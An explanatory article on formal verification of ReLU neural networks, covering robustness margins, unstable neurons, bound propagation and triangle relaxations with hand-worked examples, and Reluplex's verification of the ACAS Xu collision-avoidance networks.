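# Formal verification of neural networks: why it is slow, and how unstable ReLU neurons drive the cost

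## What verification asks, and what makes a neuron unstable

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set. In a typical case, the property is that an image classifier gives the same answer for every picture that differs slightly from a given photograph. There are far too many such pictures to test one by one, so programs called verifiers try to prove the property from the network's weights, which can take hours for a single photograph. Much of the delay comes from individual neurons that are on for some inputs in the set and off for others. Experiments since 2017 have examined in several ways how much of the verification time these neurons account for.

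*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea of proving programs correct to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short program correctly computed factorials. Turing could compare the program with the mathematical definition of a factorial. We can't prove in the same way that a network recognises cats correctly, because we have no mathematical definition of what a cat looks like. We can specify narrower requirements, such as that a collision-avoidance network should turn an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left. Robustness, the requirement that a small change to the input should not change the answer, is the most studied, partly because it makes sense for almost any classifier.

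### What the network computes

A feed-forward ReLU network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer before by fixed weights, adds the results together and adds a constant. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation, z. The neuron then applies the ReLU function, max(z, 0), which passes a positive value on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For a network with two such layers the whole computation fits on one line:

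f(x) = W₃ · max(W₂ · max(W₁x + b₁, 0) + b₂, 0) + b₃

The matrices W hold the weights, the vectors b hold the added constants, and the maximum applies to each neuron separately. The last layer has no ReLU and produces one score per class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. Verification starts after training has fixed all the weights.

Everything on that line is linear except the two maxima. Fixing every neuron as either on (z positive) or off (z negative) removes the maxima and leaves a single linear function. Such a choice is called an activation pattern. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) uses these patterns to describe a network's complexity. The input space divides into regions, roughly one for each pattern that some input produces, and the network is linear within each region. Verifying a linear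 function over a simple set is easy, but an input set can overlap a great many regions.

### The robustness property

Suppose the network correctly classifies an input x₀, such as a scan of a handwritten 7. For a perturbation radius ε, the input set is a box centred on x₀, containing every x whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets every pixel become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range, independently of the others.

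For each rival class k, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of k:

mₖ(x) = (score of the correct class at x) − (score of class k at x)

The network is robust at x₀ if every margin stays positive for every x in the box. This is called local robustness because it concerns one input and its surroundings. A proof for one image of a 7 does not carry over to other images, so a test set of 10,000 images requires 10,000 separate verifications.

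The margin is positive everywhere if its minimum is positive, so verification becomes a minimisation problem. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as a positive minimum margin over all rival classes and all allowed inputs. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) sets up one minimisation per rival class, so a classifier of ten digits needs nine.

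A verifier can prove robustness by finding a positive lower bound on the minimum, without computing the minimum itself. If the true minimum is 3, for example, a lower bound of 0.01 is enough. A negative lower bound is inconclusive, because the network may fail somewhere in the box or the bound may be too loose.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A quick way to test robustness is to attack the network. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, starts at a point in the box, repeatedly steps in the direction that shrinks the margin, and moves back to the box whenever a step leaves it. If it reaches a point with a negative margin, that point is a counterexample and proves that the network is not robust. PGD can miss counterexamples, so failing to find one does not prove that the network is robust.

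Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured the difference on classifiers of handwritten digits in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. For one network at ε = 0.4, PGD found misclassified inputs for 39.22% of the test images. Their verifier found them for 48.98% and proved the network robust on all the rest, so PGD missed an existing counterexample on nearly one image in ten. The gap was much smaller for a network of the same design trained for ε = 0.1, where PGD found misclassified inputs for 4.11% of the images and the verifier for 4.38%. PGD missed most often where the nearest counterexample was close to the edge of the allowed range.

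A stronger attack would have closed some of that gap, but even strong attacks can miss counterexamples. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain chosen points while behaving robustly elsewhere. They then ran PGD from 1,000 random starting points with 5,000 steps each, along with AutoAttack, a bundle of several attack methods, and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that none of these attacks found. In the two networks where the distance was measured, these points were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, in boxes with ε of 0.5 and 0.2. An attack can easily step over such a small region. Because these counterexamples were planted, they don't show how common such points are in ordinary networks.

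### What a run can return

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on the field's yearly contest, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) define a problem instance as a network, a property and a time limit. A run on an instance can end with a proof that the property holds, a counterexample, or no answer. No answer usually means that time ran out (a timeout), though some tools stop early and report "unknown", and some crash. The contest awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives nothing for a run without an answer, and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer.

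A counterexample is easier for an outsider to check than a proof, because one can simply run the network on it. The 2026 organisers did this with one fixed piece of software and required the input to lie exactly within the allowed set. They tolerated a discrepancy of 0.0001 in the output, since different programs round differently, but a counterexample that needed this tolerance could not overturn another tool's proof. A verdict of "proved" usually comes with nothing that is as easy to check. When one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the organisers have little to test the claim against. We learn nothing about the network from a timeout, only that the verifier did not reach an answer in the time it had.

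### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if it reaches a definite answer on every instance, given enough time. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" however long it runs, because it works with an approximation of the network. Li and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between scalability and tightness.

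Incomplete verifiers are fast, but they fail to prove many true properties. When Tjeng and colleagues compared the incomplete methods of their day with exact results on small digit classifiers, the best guaranteed radius was less than half the true one. A network that was robust up to ε = 0.1 would have been certified only up to 0.05. Complete verifiers avoid this loss, but they have no useful guarantee on running time, since the problem is NP-complete and the worst case grows exponentially. In practice everyone sets a time limit, so complete verifiers also leave some instances unanswered. Unlike incomplete verifiers, though, they can answer more instances when given more time.

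Soundness also forces a verifier to be pessimistic when it approximates, because it has to allow for every value the network might produce. Almost all verifiers in the literature are sound in theory, but bugs in their code can produce false proofs. Zhou and colleagues ran several tools on their planted counterexamples. For one network with an average-pooling layer (a layer that averages small patches of an image), two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported proofs for all nine instances that contained a counterexample. Both tools used a software library that made a mistaken assumption about pooling, which its developers have since fixed. Troxell and colleagues found a different bug that also produced false proofs, and it has been fixed too. Proofs can also fail to carry over to the network in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits differences between a full-precision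 model and its deployed version to mislead every sound verifier the researchers knew of. The proofs still have value, but they apply to an idealised network and come from a program that may contain errors.

### Stable and unstable neurons

Before it attempts the margin, a verifier typically computes two numbers for each neuron, a lower bound l and an upper bound u, such that the pre-activation z lies between them for every input in the box. A small worked example in the next section shows how. Tjeng and colleagues sort neurons by these two numbers:

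- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on. It passes z through unchanged, and the verifier can drop the maximum.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off. Its output is zero for the whole box.
- If l < 0 < u, the bounds leave the neuron's state open, and the neuron is unstable.

A neuron that is always on or always off over this box is stable, and acts as a linear function there. If every neuron were stable, the whole network would be linear over the box, and finding the smallest margin would be trivial. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) therefore expect a network of 1,000 neurons with 100 unstable ones to be much easier to verify than one with 200 neurons, all unstable.

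Whether a neuron is stable depends on the input box as well as the neuron. A neuron may be stable around one image and unstable around another, and one that is stable at a small ε may become unstable at a larger ε.

The bounds l and u must enclose the true range of z, but they can be wider than it. For example, a neuron's pre-activation might range from 0.2 to 3 over the box while the verifier's bounds are −1 and 4. The neuron is on for every allowed input, but the verifier counts it as unstable. Xiao and colleagues first define a neuron as unstable if two allowed inputs give its pre-activation opposite signs. They then replace this definition with the test on l and u, because the true range is hard to compute and the verifier has only the bounds. A neuron that the verifier counts as unstable may therefore be stable under the first definition, with bounds too loose to show it.

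Correct bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable, but not the reverse, because a neuron that really changes state always has a lower bound below zero and an upper bound above it. Tightening the bounds can therefore move a neuron out of the unstable group but never into it, as *PREMAP* (2024) also notes.

The number of neurons that only appear unstable depends on the bounding method and on depth. Xiao and colleagues counted unstable neurons in a small digit classifier at ε = 0.1, once with simple interval bounds and once with tighter bounds from linear programming, a standard optimisation technique.

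| Average unstable neurons per image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter bounds | 21.64 | 64.73 | 14.67 |
| Interval bounds | 21.64 | 65.34 | 33.51 |

In the first layer the two methods agree, because the pixels vary independently and interval bounds are exact there. Interval bounds are not exact deeper in the network, where values can depend on each other. If one value from an earlier layer rises whenever another falls, interval bounds still allow for both being low at once. By the third layer, more than half of the neurons that interval bounds mark as unstable are stable. The paper labels its lower counts "exact", but linear programming also gives approximate bounds, so some of the remaining 14.67 may be stable too. To find out, a verifier would have to solve a hard optimisation problem for each neuron, which *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*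 (2021) rules out for large networks.

Neurons that only appear unstable because the bounds are loose slow the solver, just as truly unstable ones do. Plate and colleagues took 1,080 small networks and had a solver find the lowest output of each, first with interval bounds and then with tighter ones. The tighter bounds raised the share of provably stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points on average. The typical solving time fell to 57% of what it had been, counting only problems that the solver finished both ways, even though the networks computed the same functions as before. Some of this speedup comes from neurons that stay unstable, since tighter bounds help the solver with those too. A count of unstable neurons therefore depends partly on the bounding method. Troxell and colleagues count with interval bounds, for example, so their figures are not directly comparable with counts from a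 tighter method.

A verifier can handle an unstable neuron by relaxing it or by splitting the problem. Relaxation replaces the neuron's bent line with a simpler shape that contains every value the neuron can take. This keeps the computation small but pushes the lower bound on the margin below the true minimum, perhaps below zero. Splitting creates one subproblem with the neuron on and another with it off. This removes the approximation for that neuron but doubles the number of subproblems, so splitting on 20 neurons can produce about a million. Loose bounds in one layer also loosen the bounds in the next, which makes more neurons there appear unstable and leaves the verifier with more neurons to relax or split. Experiments on how much computation verification takes measure the gap between the computed bound and the true margin, the number of subproblems the verifier has to solve to close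 that gap, or both.

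## A two-neuron network worked by hand

A network with one input x and two ReLU neurons is small enough to work out both the gap and the number of subproblems by hand. Neuron 1 has pre-activation z₁ = x + 1 and output h₁ = max(x + 1, 0). Neuron 2 has pre-activation z₂ = x and output h₂ = max(x, 0). The margin is

f(x) = 0.5 + h₁ − h₂

and the input box is centred on x₀ = 2, so it runs from 2 − ε to 2 + ε.

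Neuron 1 switches on at x = −1 and neuron 2 at x = 0, which gives three cases:

- If x ≤ −1, both neurons are off and f = 0.5.
- If −1 ≤ x ≤ 0, only neuron 1 is on, and f = x + 1.5 climbs from 0.5 to 1.5.
- If x ≥ 0, both are on and f = 0.5 + (x + 1) − x = 1.5.

The margin never drops below 0.5, so the network is robust at every radius. A verifier doesn't have this list of cases, though, and whether it can prove robustness depends on how it computes its bounds.

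### Interval arithmetic

Take ε = 1, so that x lies between 1 and 3. Then z₁ lies between 2 and 4 and z₂ between 1 and 3. Both neurons are on over this whole range, so both are stable, and f is exactly 1.5.

Interval arithmetic, the cheapest way to bound a network, replaces every value with a lower and an upper limit and passes these limits forward. Albarghouthi gives the rules. For a weighted sum, add up the smallest value that each term can take to get the lower limit, and the largest to get the upper limit. A negative weight swaps a term's two limits. For a ReLU, apply the function to both limits. The smallest margin is then the smallest h₁ combined with the largest h₂:

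f ≥ 0.5 + 2 − 3 = −0.5

The bound is negative, so the proof fails even though no neuron is unstable. A margin of −0.5 would need h₁ = 2, which occurs at x = 1, and h₂ = 3, which occurs at x = 3. No single input produces both values, but interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the two neurons share x. Albarghouthi gives a starker example of a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always zero, yet for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1.

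The pre-activation bounds were exact, and the error arose only when the last layer combined the two neurons. For small radii, the interval bound on this margin is 1.5 − 2ε, so interval arithmetic proves robustness only when ε is below 0.75.

### Linear bound propagation

The remedy is to carry formulas instead of numbers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used version called CROWN. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. At each ReLU layer, it replaces every neuron's output with a linear expression in that neuron's pre-activation, then writes the pre-activation in terms of the layer before. This leaves one linear expression in the input x. Its minimum over a box is easy to find by setting each coordinate to whichever end of its range makes the expression smaller.

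At ε = 1 the replacements are exact, with h₁ = x + 1 and h₂ = x. Substituting them gives f = 0.5 + (x + 1) − x = 1.5. The x terms cancel before any number replaces x, and the bound equals the true margin.

In a deeper network the verifier also needs limits for the hidden neurons, so it treats each one as if it were the output and runs the same backward pass. Zhang and colleagues give the time for m layers of n neurons as on the order of m²n³. They bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. Verifiers can save some of this work by starting with intervals. Luna, a tool that LeCates and Wu (2026) describe in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, first runs interval arithmetic through the whole network and then computes tighter limits only for the neurons that still look unstable.

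### The triangle relaxation

At ε = 4, the input runs from −2 to 6. z₁ lies between −1 and 7 and z₂ between −2 and 6, so both neurons are unstable. Neither output equals a single linear expression any more, so the verifier needs a relaxation.

The standard one comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation limits l and u, the output h satisfies three inequalities:

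h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a plot of h against z, the constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU follows the two lower sides. The gap between the ReLU and the top side is largest at z = 0, where it equals u|l|/(u − l), and the triangle's area is u|l|/2. For neuron 1 the largest gap is 0.875 and the area is 3.5. For neuron 2 they are 1.5 and 6. Both measures approach zero as l or u does, so a neuron that is only just unstable adds little error. For a fixed distance between l and u, the largest gap occurs when zero is midway between them.

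Bound propagation can't use all three inequalities at once, because it needs a single linear expression on each side. The upper expression is the top of the triangle. For the lower one, any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do, since such a line never rises above the ReLU. The sign in front of a neuron decides which expression applies. In f = 0.5 + h₁ − h₂, a small h₁ lowers the margin, so neuron 1 gets its lower line, and a large h₂ lowers it, so neuron 2 gets its upper line:

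h₁ ≥ α(x + 1)

h₂ ≤ 6(x + 2)/8 = 0.75x + 1.5

Substituting both gives

f ≥ 0.5 + α(x + 1) − 0.75x − 1.5 = (α − 0.75)x + α − 1

For any α between 0 and 1, this holds for every x from −2 to 6, but the resulting bounds differ a great deal depending on α.

| Slope α | Linear bound on f | Where it is lowest | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75x − 1 | x = 6 | −5.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | everywhere | −0.25 |
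| 0.875 | 0.125x − 0.125 | x = −2 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 0.25x | x = −2 | −0.5 |

With α = 0, the method gives the same bound as interval arithmetic, 0.5 + 0 − 6 = −5.5. The best slope brings the bound within 0.75 of the true minimum of 0.5, but the bound is still negative, so it does not prove that the output is positive.

### Choosing the slope

No slope is best for a neuron alone, because a steeper lower line fits the ReLU better to the right of zero but worse to the left. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) therefore counts every slope from 0 to 1 as giving a tightest possible lower line. It also reports that tighter lines at the neurons can produce looser bounds at the output.

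Early methods chose α by a fixed rule. CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Neuron 1 has u = 7 and l = −1, so CROWN uses α = 1 and gets a bound of −0.5. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with slope u/(u − l). That slope is 0.875 for neuron 1, which gives a tighter bound of −0.375. But CROWN's rule usually did better in tests by Zhang and colleagues. When every pixel could change independently, it certified radii 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer digit classifier and 26% larger on a seven-layer classifier of small colour photographs, averaged over 100 images each.

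Both rules look only at the neuron's own limits. The best slope here is 0.75 because the x terms then cancel against neuron 2's upper line, which also has slope 0.75, and this cannot be worked out from neuron 1 alone. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore tunes the slopes by gradient steps to raise the final bound. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop tuning at any time. In the example, a slope of α gives a bound of 7α − 5.5 up to α = 0.75 and 0.5 − α beyond it, and the gradient leads to the peak at −0.25. This method, called α-CROWN, underlies both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which LeCates and Wu list as the top two tools in the two competitions before their paper.

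The best bound that any method can prove from the triangles alone is −0.25. At x = −1, the values h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.75 satisfy all six inequalities and give a margin of −0.25, so the inequalities cannot rule that margin out. Xu and colleagues point to the general result that, with l and u fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program over all the triangles. In deeper networks, tuning the slopes can give a better bound than such a program, because better slopes in early layers also tighten l and u in later ones. Our network has a single hidden layer whose limits are already exact, so tuning cannot improve the bound in this way.

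The remaining error comes from relaxing each neuron separately. As x varies, z₁ always equals z₂ + 1, so the pair (z₁, z₂) stays on a line segment. The triangles, however, use only the separate limits of z₁ and z₂, which describe a rectangle around that segment, including a corner where z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 6. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this geometric loss in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. They distinguish it from functional loss, which comes from poorly chosen linear bounds over whatever set the verifier uses. On the segment, h₁ is never smaller than h₂, so a verifier that kept the relation between the two neurons could immediately conclude that f ≥ 0.5.

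The triangle relaxation can give an exact bound even when two neurons are unstable. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a small network with two inputs between −2 and 2 and output y = −max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(−x₁ − x₂, 0). The property to prove is y > −5. The input to each ReLU ranges from −4 to 4, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −8 on y. With z = x₁ + x₂, the upper lines of the two triangles are 0.5z + 2 and −0.5z + 2. They add up to 4, so y ≥ −4, which is the true minimum and proves the property without a split. (The paper prints a refined lower bound of −3, which must be a mistake because the input (2, 2) gives −4.) The bound is exact because y is lowest at the ends of z's range, where the upper lines touch the ReLUs.

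### Splitting one neuron

For our network at ε = 4, the relaxation fails, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits on neuron 2. Since z₂ = x, this cuts the input range at zero.

With neuron 2 on, x lies between 0 and 6 and z₁ between 1 and 7, so neuron 1 is also stable and f = 1.5. With neuron 2 off, h₂ = 0 and f = 0.5 + h₁, which is at least 0.5 because a ReLU output is never negative. Both subproblems have a positive lower bound, and together they cover the whole range, so the proof is complete. Neuron 1 is still unstable in the second subproblem, but the verifier doesn't need to split it.

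Two neurons have four combinations of on and off, but the proof needed only two subproblems. One of the four combinations can't occur, because neuron 1 is off only when x ≤ −1 and neuron 2 is on only when x ≥ 0. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives a similar example with two inputs, where switching one neuron off forces the other off too and settles that branch immediately. The number of unstable neurons therefore sets an upper limit on the number of subproblems, but the actual number can be far lower.

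A verifier can also compute a negative bound for a subproblem that contains no inputs because its combination of neuron states is impossible. If the verifier sets h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x and propagates bounds over the original range, it gets f = 0.5 − x, which falls to −5.5 at x = 6. The contradiction is obvious with one input but may not be in a deep network. Xu and colleagues proved that a search relying only on such bounds can remain undecided even after splitting every neuron. Their verifier calls a linear-programming solver when it gets stuck, to detect the empty subproblems.

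Splitting on neuron 1 also works if the verifier then recomputes its limits. When neuron 1 is off, x ≤ −1, so neuron 2 is also off and f = 0.5. When neuron 1 is on, x runs from −1 to 6 and the new upper line for neuron 2 is 6(x + 1)/7, so f ≥ 0.5 + (x + 1)/7 ≥ 0.5. If the verifier keeps the old lower limit of −2 for neuron 2, it gets only f ≥ 0.25x, which is −0.25 at x = −1, and it has to split again. Bunel and colleagues found that recomputing the limits is worthwhile but takes a lot of computation in larger networks, where updating only some of the layers is sometimes enough.

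One way to choose which neuron to split is to compare the neurons' errors at a point where the relaxation fails. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, call a point a spurious counterexample if the relaxed network violates the property there but the real network does not. In our example that point is x = −1, where the relaxed margin is −0.25 and the true margin is 0.5. Neuron 1's relaxed output is correct there, so the whole error of 0.75 comes from neuron 2, and neuron 2 is the natural one to split. The neuron with the wider range does not always contribute the larger error. In an example from the same paper, one neuron has limits −2 and 18 and another has limits −4 and 4, but at the failing point the first contributes an error of 1 and the second an error of 2.

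A split can also change which slope is best. In the subproblem with neuron 2 off, z₁ lies between −1 and 1 and the bound is 0.5 + α(x + 1). The best choice is now α = 0, which gives 0.5. CROWN's rule still picks α = 1, since u equals |l|, and returns −0.5. At ε = 4.1 the same subproblem has limits of −1.1 and 1, so the rule switches to α = 0 and the bound rises to 0.5. The larger input set gets the better bound. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* that under CROWN's rule, tighter limits on a neuron can produce looser bounds on the output.

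### Changing the radius

Neuron 2 becomes unstable when 2 − ε drops below zero, and neuron 1 when 3 − ε does. The network therefore has no unstable neurons for ε ≤ 2, one for 2 < ε ≤ 3, and two for ε > 3. The table compares the lower bounds before any split.

| ε | Unstable neurons | Interval arithmetic | CROWN's rule | Best slope | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
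| 2.5 | 1 | −3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.5 | 2 | −5 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | −5.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | −6.5 | −1.5 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

The first unstable neuron does not loosen the bound. Between ε = 2 and ε = 3, the relaxed bound is 3.5 − ε, which equals the true minimum because the margin is lowest at the left end of the range, where the upper line touches the ReLU.

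Above ε = 3 the relaxed margin is lowest at x = −1, now inside the range, where neuron 2's upper line has risen above zero although the neuron is off. The height of the line at that point is (2 + ε)(ε − 3)/(2ε), so the best bound is

f ≥ 0.5 − (2 + ε)(ε − 3)/(2ε)

It reaches zero when ε² − 2ε − 6 = 0, at ε = 1 + √7 ≈ 3.65. From that radius on, the relaxation can't prove the property without a split, although the property holds at every radius. With a poorer slope, the relaxation fails at a smaller radius, 3.5 with CROWN's rule and about 3.54 with Fast-Lin's.

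According to Chiu and colleagues, verification gets harder as the radius grows because the number of unstable neurons rises quickly and the relaxations become looser. In this network, the number of unstable neurons stays at two once ε passes 3, but the bound keeps falling, eventually by about half a unit for each unit of radius. A well-tuned relaxation proves the property at ε = 3.5 but fails at ε = 4, even though the same two neurons are unstable at both radii. The number of subproblems hardly changes, however, because splitting on neuron 2 gives the same two easy cases however large the radius becomes.

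### The same margin from a different network

Looseness also depends on how a network computes its output. The margin f can equally be written with one neuron feeding the other:

f(x) = 0.5 + max(1 − max(−x, 0), 0)

This version agrees with the original at every x. At ε = 4 the first neuron's pre-activation, −x, lies between −6 and 2, so its output lies between 0 and 2. The second neuron's pre-activation then lies between −1 and 1, and its output between 0 and 1. Both neurons are unstable, yet plain interval arithmetic gives the exact range of the margin, 0.5 to 1.5, and it is exact at every other radius too. Each value in this version feeds into only one later step, so interval arithmetic loses no information about how two neurons are related.

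A network can't always be rewritten this way. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) recalls an earlier result that for some convex, piecewise linear functions of one variable, no ReLU network has exact interval bounds. The paper shows that tighter relaxations enlarge the set of one-variable functions for which some network can be bounded exactly.

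## Reluplex and the ACAS Xu aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analyzed networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, when dedicated verifiers could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Some of its proofs ran for more than a day and needed hundreds of thousands of splits, compared with one split for the two-neuron network.

### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It uses measurements of its own aircraft and a nearby intruder to select one of five advisories: clear of conflict, meaning the aircraft can keep its course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified aircraft computers. They then trained 45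 small networks as a prototype replacement for the table. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

Seven quantities describe an encounter. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. The other five are the network's inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and gives one score per advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas an image classifier chooses the class with the highest.

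Earlier certification work had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote down ten properties the networks should satisfy and searched for inputs that violate them.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time, without timeouts | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
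| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours | 372,903 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | 84 proofs | 11 hours | 76,020 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proof | 5 hours | 58,914 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – | – |
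| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advisories in one input region each | 1 each | 3 proofs | 83 hours | 864,018 |

The 171 checks produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and five timeouts. The proofs and counterexamples took about ten days of computing. The developers accepted the counterexamples to property 2 because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, an input for which the network's output did not match the lookup table.

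All 45 networks have the same number of neurons, but proof times varied widely. They averaged five minutes for property 4 and nearly three hours for property 1. Proving property 6 on a single network took 50 hours.

Katz and colleagues also checked the local robustness of one network around five inputs. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for ε = 0.01, 22 minutes for ε = 0.05 and four hours for ε = 0.1. A tenfold increase in the radius made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. A larger radius doesn't always make verification slower, though. At another input, Reluplex took 609 seconds to prove robustness for ε = 0.025 but only 24 seconds to find a counterexample for ε = 0.05.

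### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. It gives each neuron two variables, the pre-activation z and the output h. The weights become linear equations, and the input set and the property violation being searched for become bounds on the variables. Simplex can handle these equations and bounds, but not the remaining condition, h = max(z, 0) for every neuron, because it is not linear. Reluplex lets the variables violate this condition temporarily and repairs them later.

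Katz and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a network with one input x, two hidden neurons with z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, and output y = h₁ + h₂. The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Every variable starts at 0, and the solver fixes one violation at a time:

1. The output y = 0 is below its lower bound, so the solver raises y to 0.5.
2. Now y = h₁ + h₂ fails, so the solver raises h₁ to 0.5.
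3. All equations and bounds hold again, but h₁ is 0.5 while z₁ is 0, which violates the ReLU condition. The solver raises z₁ to 0.5.
4. Now z₁ = x fails, so the solver raises x to 0.5.
5. Finally z₂ = −x fails, so the solver lowers z₂ to −0.5. The output h₂ = 0 is already correct for that value.

Every condition now holds, and x = 0.5 answers the question without a single split.

In step 3, the solver could also have lowered h₁ back to 0. Either repair can break another constraint, and the same neuron may need repairing repeatedly. Reluplex therefore counts each neuron's repairs and splits on the neuron after five, a number that worked well in trials. If a variable in a subproblem is out of bounds and no other variable can move to bring it back, that subproblem has no solution, and the solver backtracks to try another case. If it rules out every subproblem, no violating input exists and the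 property holds.

The solver also tightens the bounds on its variables as it runs, which can make more neurons stable without a split. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often made all the others stable. If the bounds contradict each other, the solver traces the contradiction to the split that caused it. If that was the fifth of eight nested splits, for example, the solver can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once, without exploring their other halves.

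Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed. It monitors and corrects for rounding error, but this does not guarantee that its proofs are sound.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on these networks. Katz and colleagues gave them eight simple questions, each asking whether an output could reach a certain value, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex answered all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, answered three in one second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it had to split only on the five that timed out. Of four solvers that combine logic with arithmetic, two answered two questions each and two answered none.

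### Why the worst case is exponential

Fixing an activation pattern makes the network linear, so searching for a violation within that pattern means solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time. A network with U unstable neurons has at most 2^U patterns, so checking them all could require up to 2^U linear programs. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, the maximum would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear programs.

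Reluplex needed far fewer cases than that. For property 1, its deepest chain of nested splits was 47 on average. A complete tree of that depth has about 140 trillion branches, but the solver made only about 37,000 splits per network. The number of splits doesn't determine the running time. The only proof for property 2 needed 88,388 splits and took under eight minutes, while the proof for property 10 needed 88,520 and took five and a half hours.

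A better solver might prune the tree further, but almost certainly no solver can always prune it to a manageable size, because verification is NP-complete.

### Building a logic formula from neurons

The proof uses 3-SAT, a classic problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true at once. No known algorithm solves every such formula in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Katz and colleagues translated formulas into networks, so that a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every formula quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired two flaws in the proof and found a simpler network. One of their examples has four variables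 and three clauses:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₁) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

The network has one input per variable, set to 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not X" becomes 1 − x. Each clause gets one neuron, which computes max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three terms. The neuron outputs 0 if at least one term is 1, and outputs 1 as a penalty for a false clause if all three are 0. The neuron for the third clause computes max(0, 1 − (1 − x₁) − x₂ − x₃).

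This works as long as every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts any number in between. For any formula, setting every input to ½ gives each clause s = 1.5 and no penalty. The network therefore needs extra neurons to detect inputs between 0 and 1.

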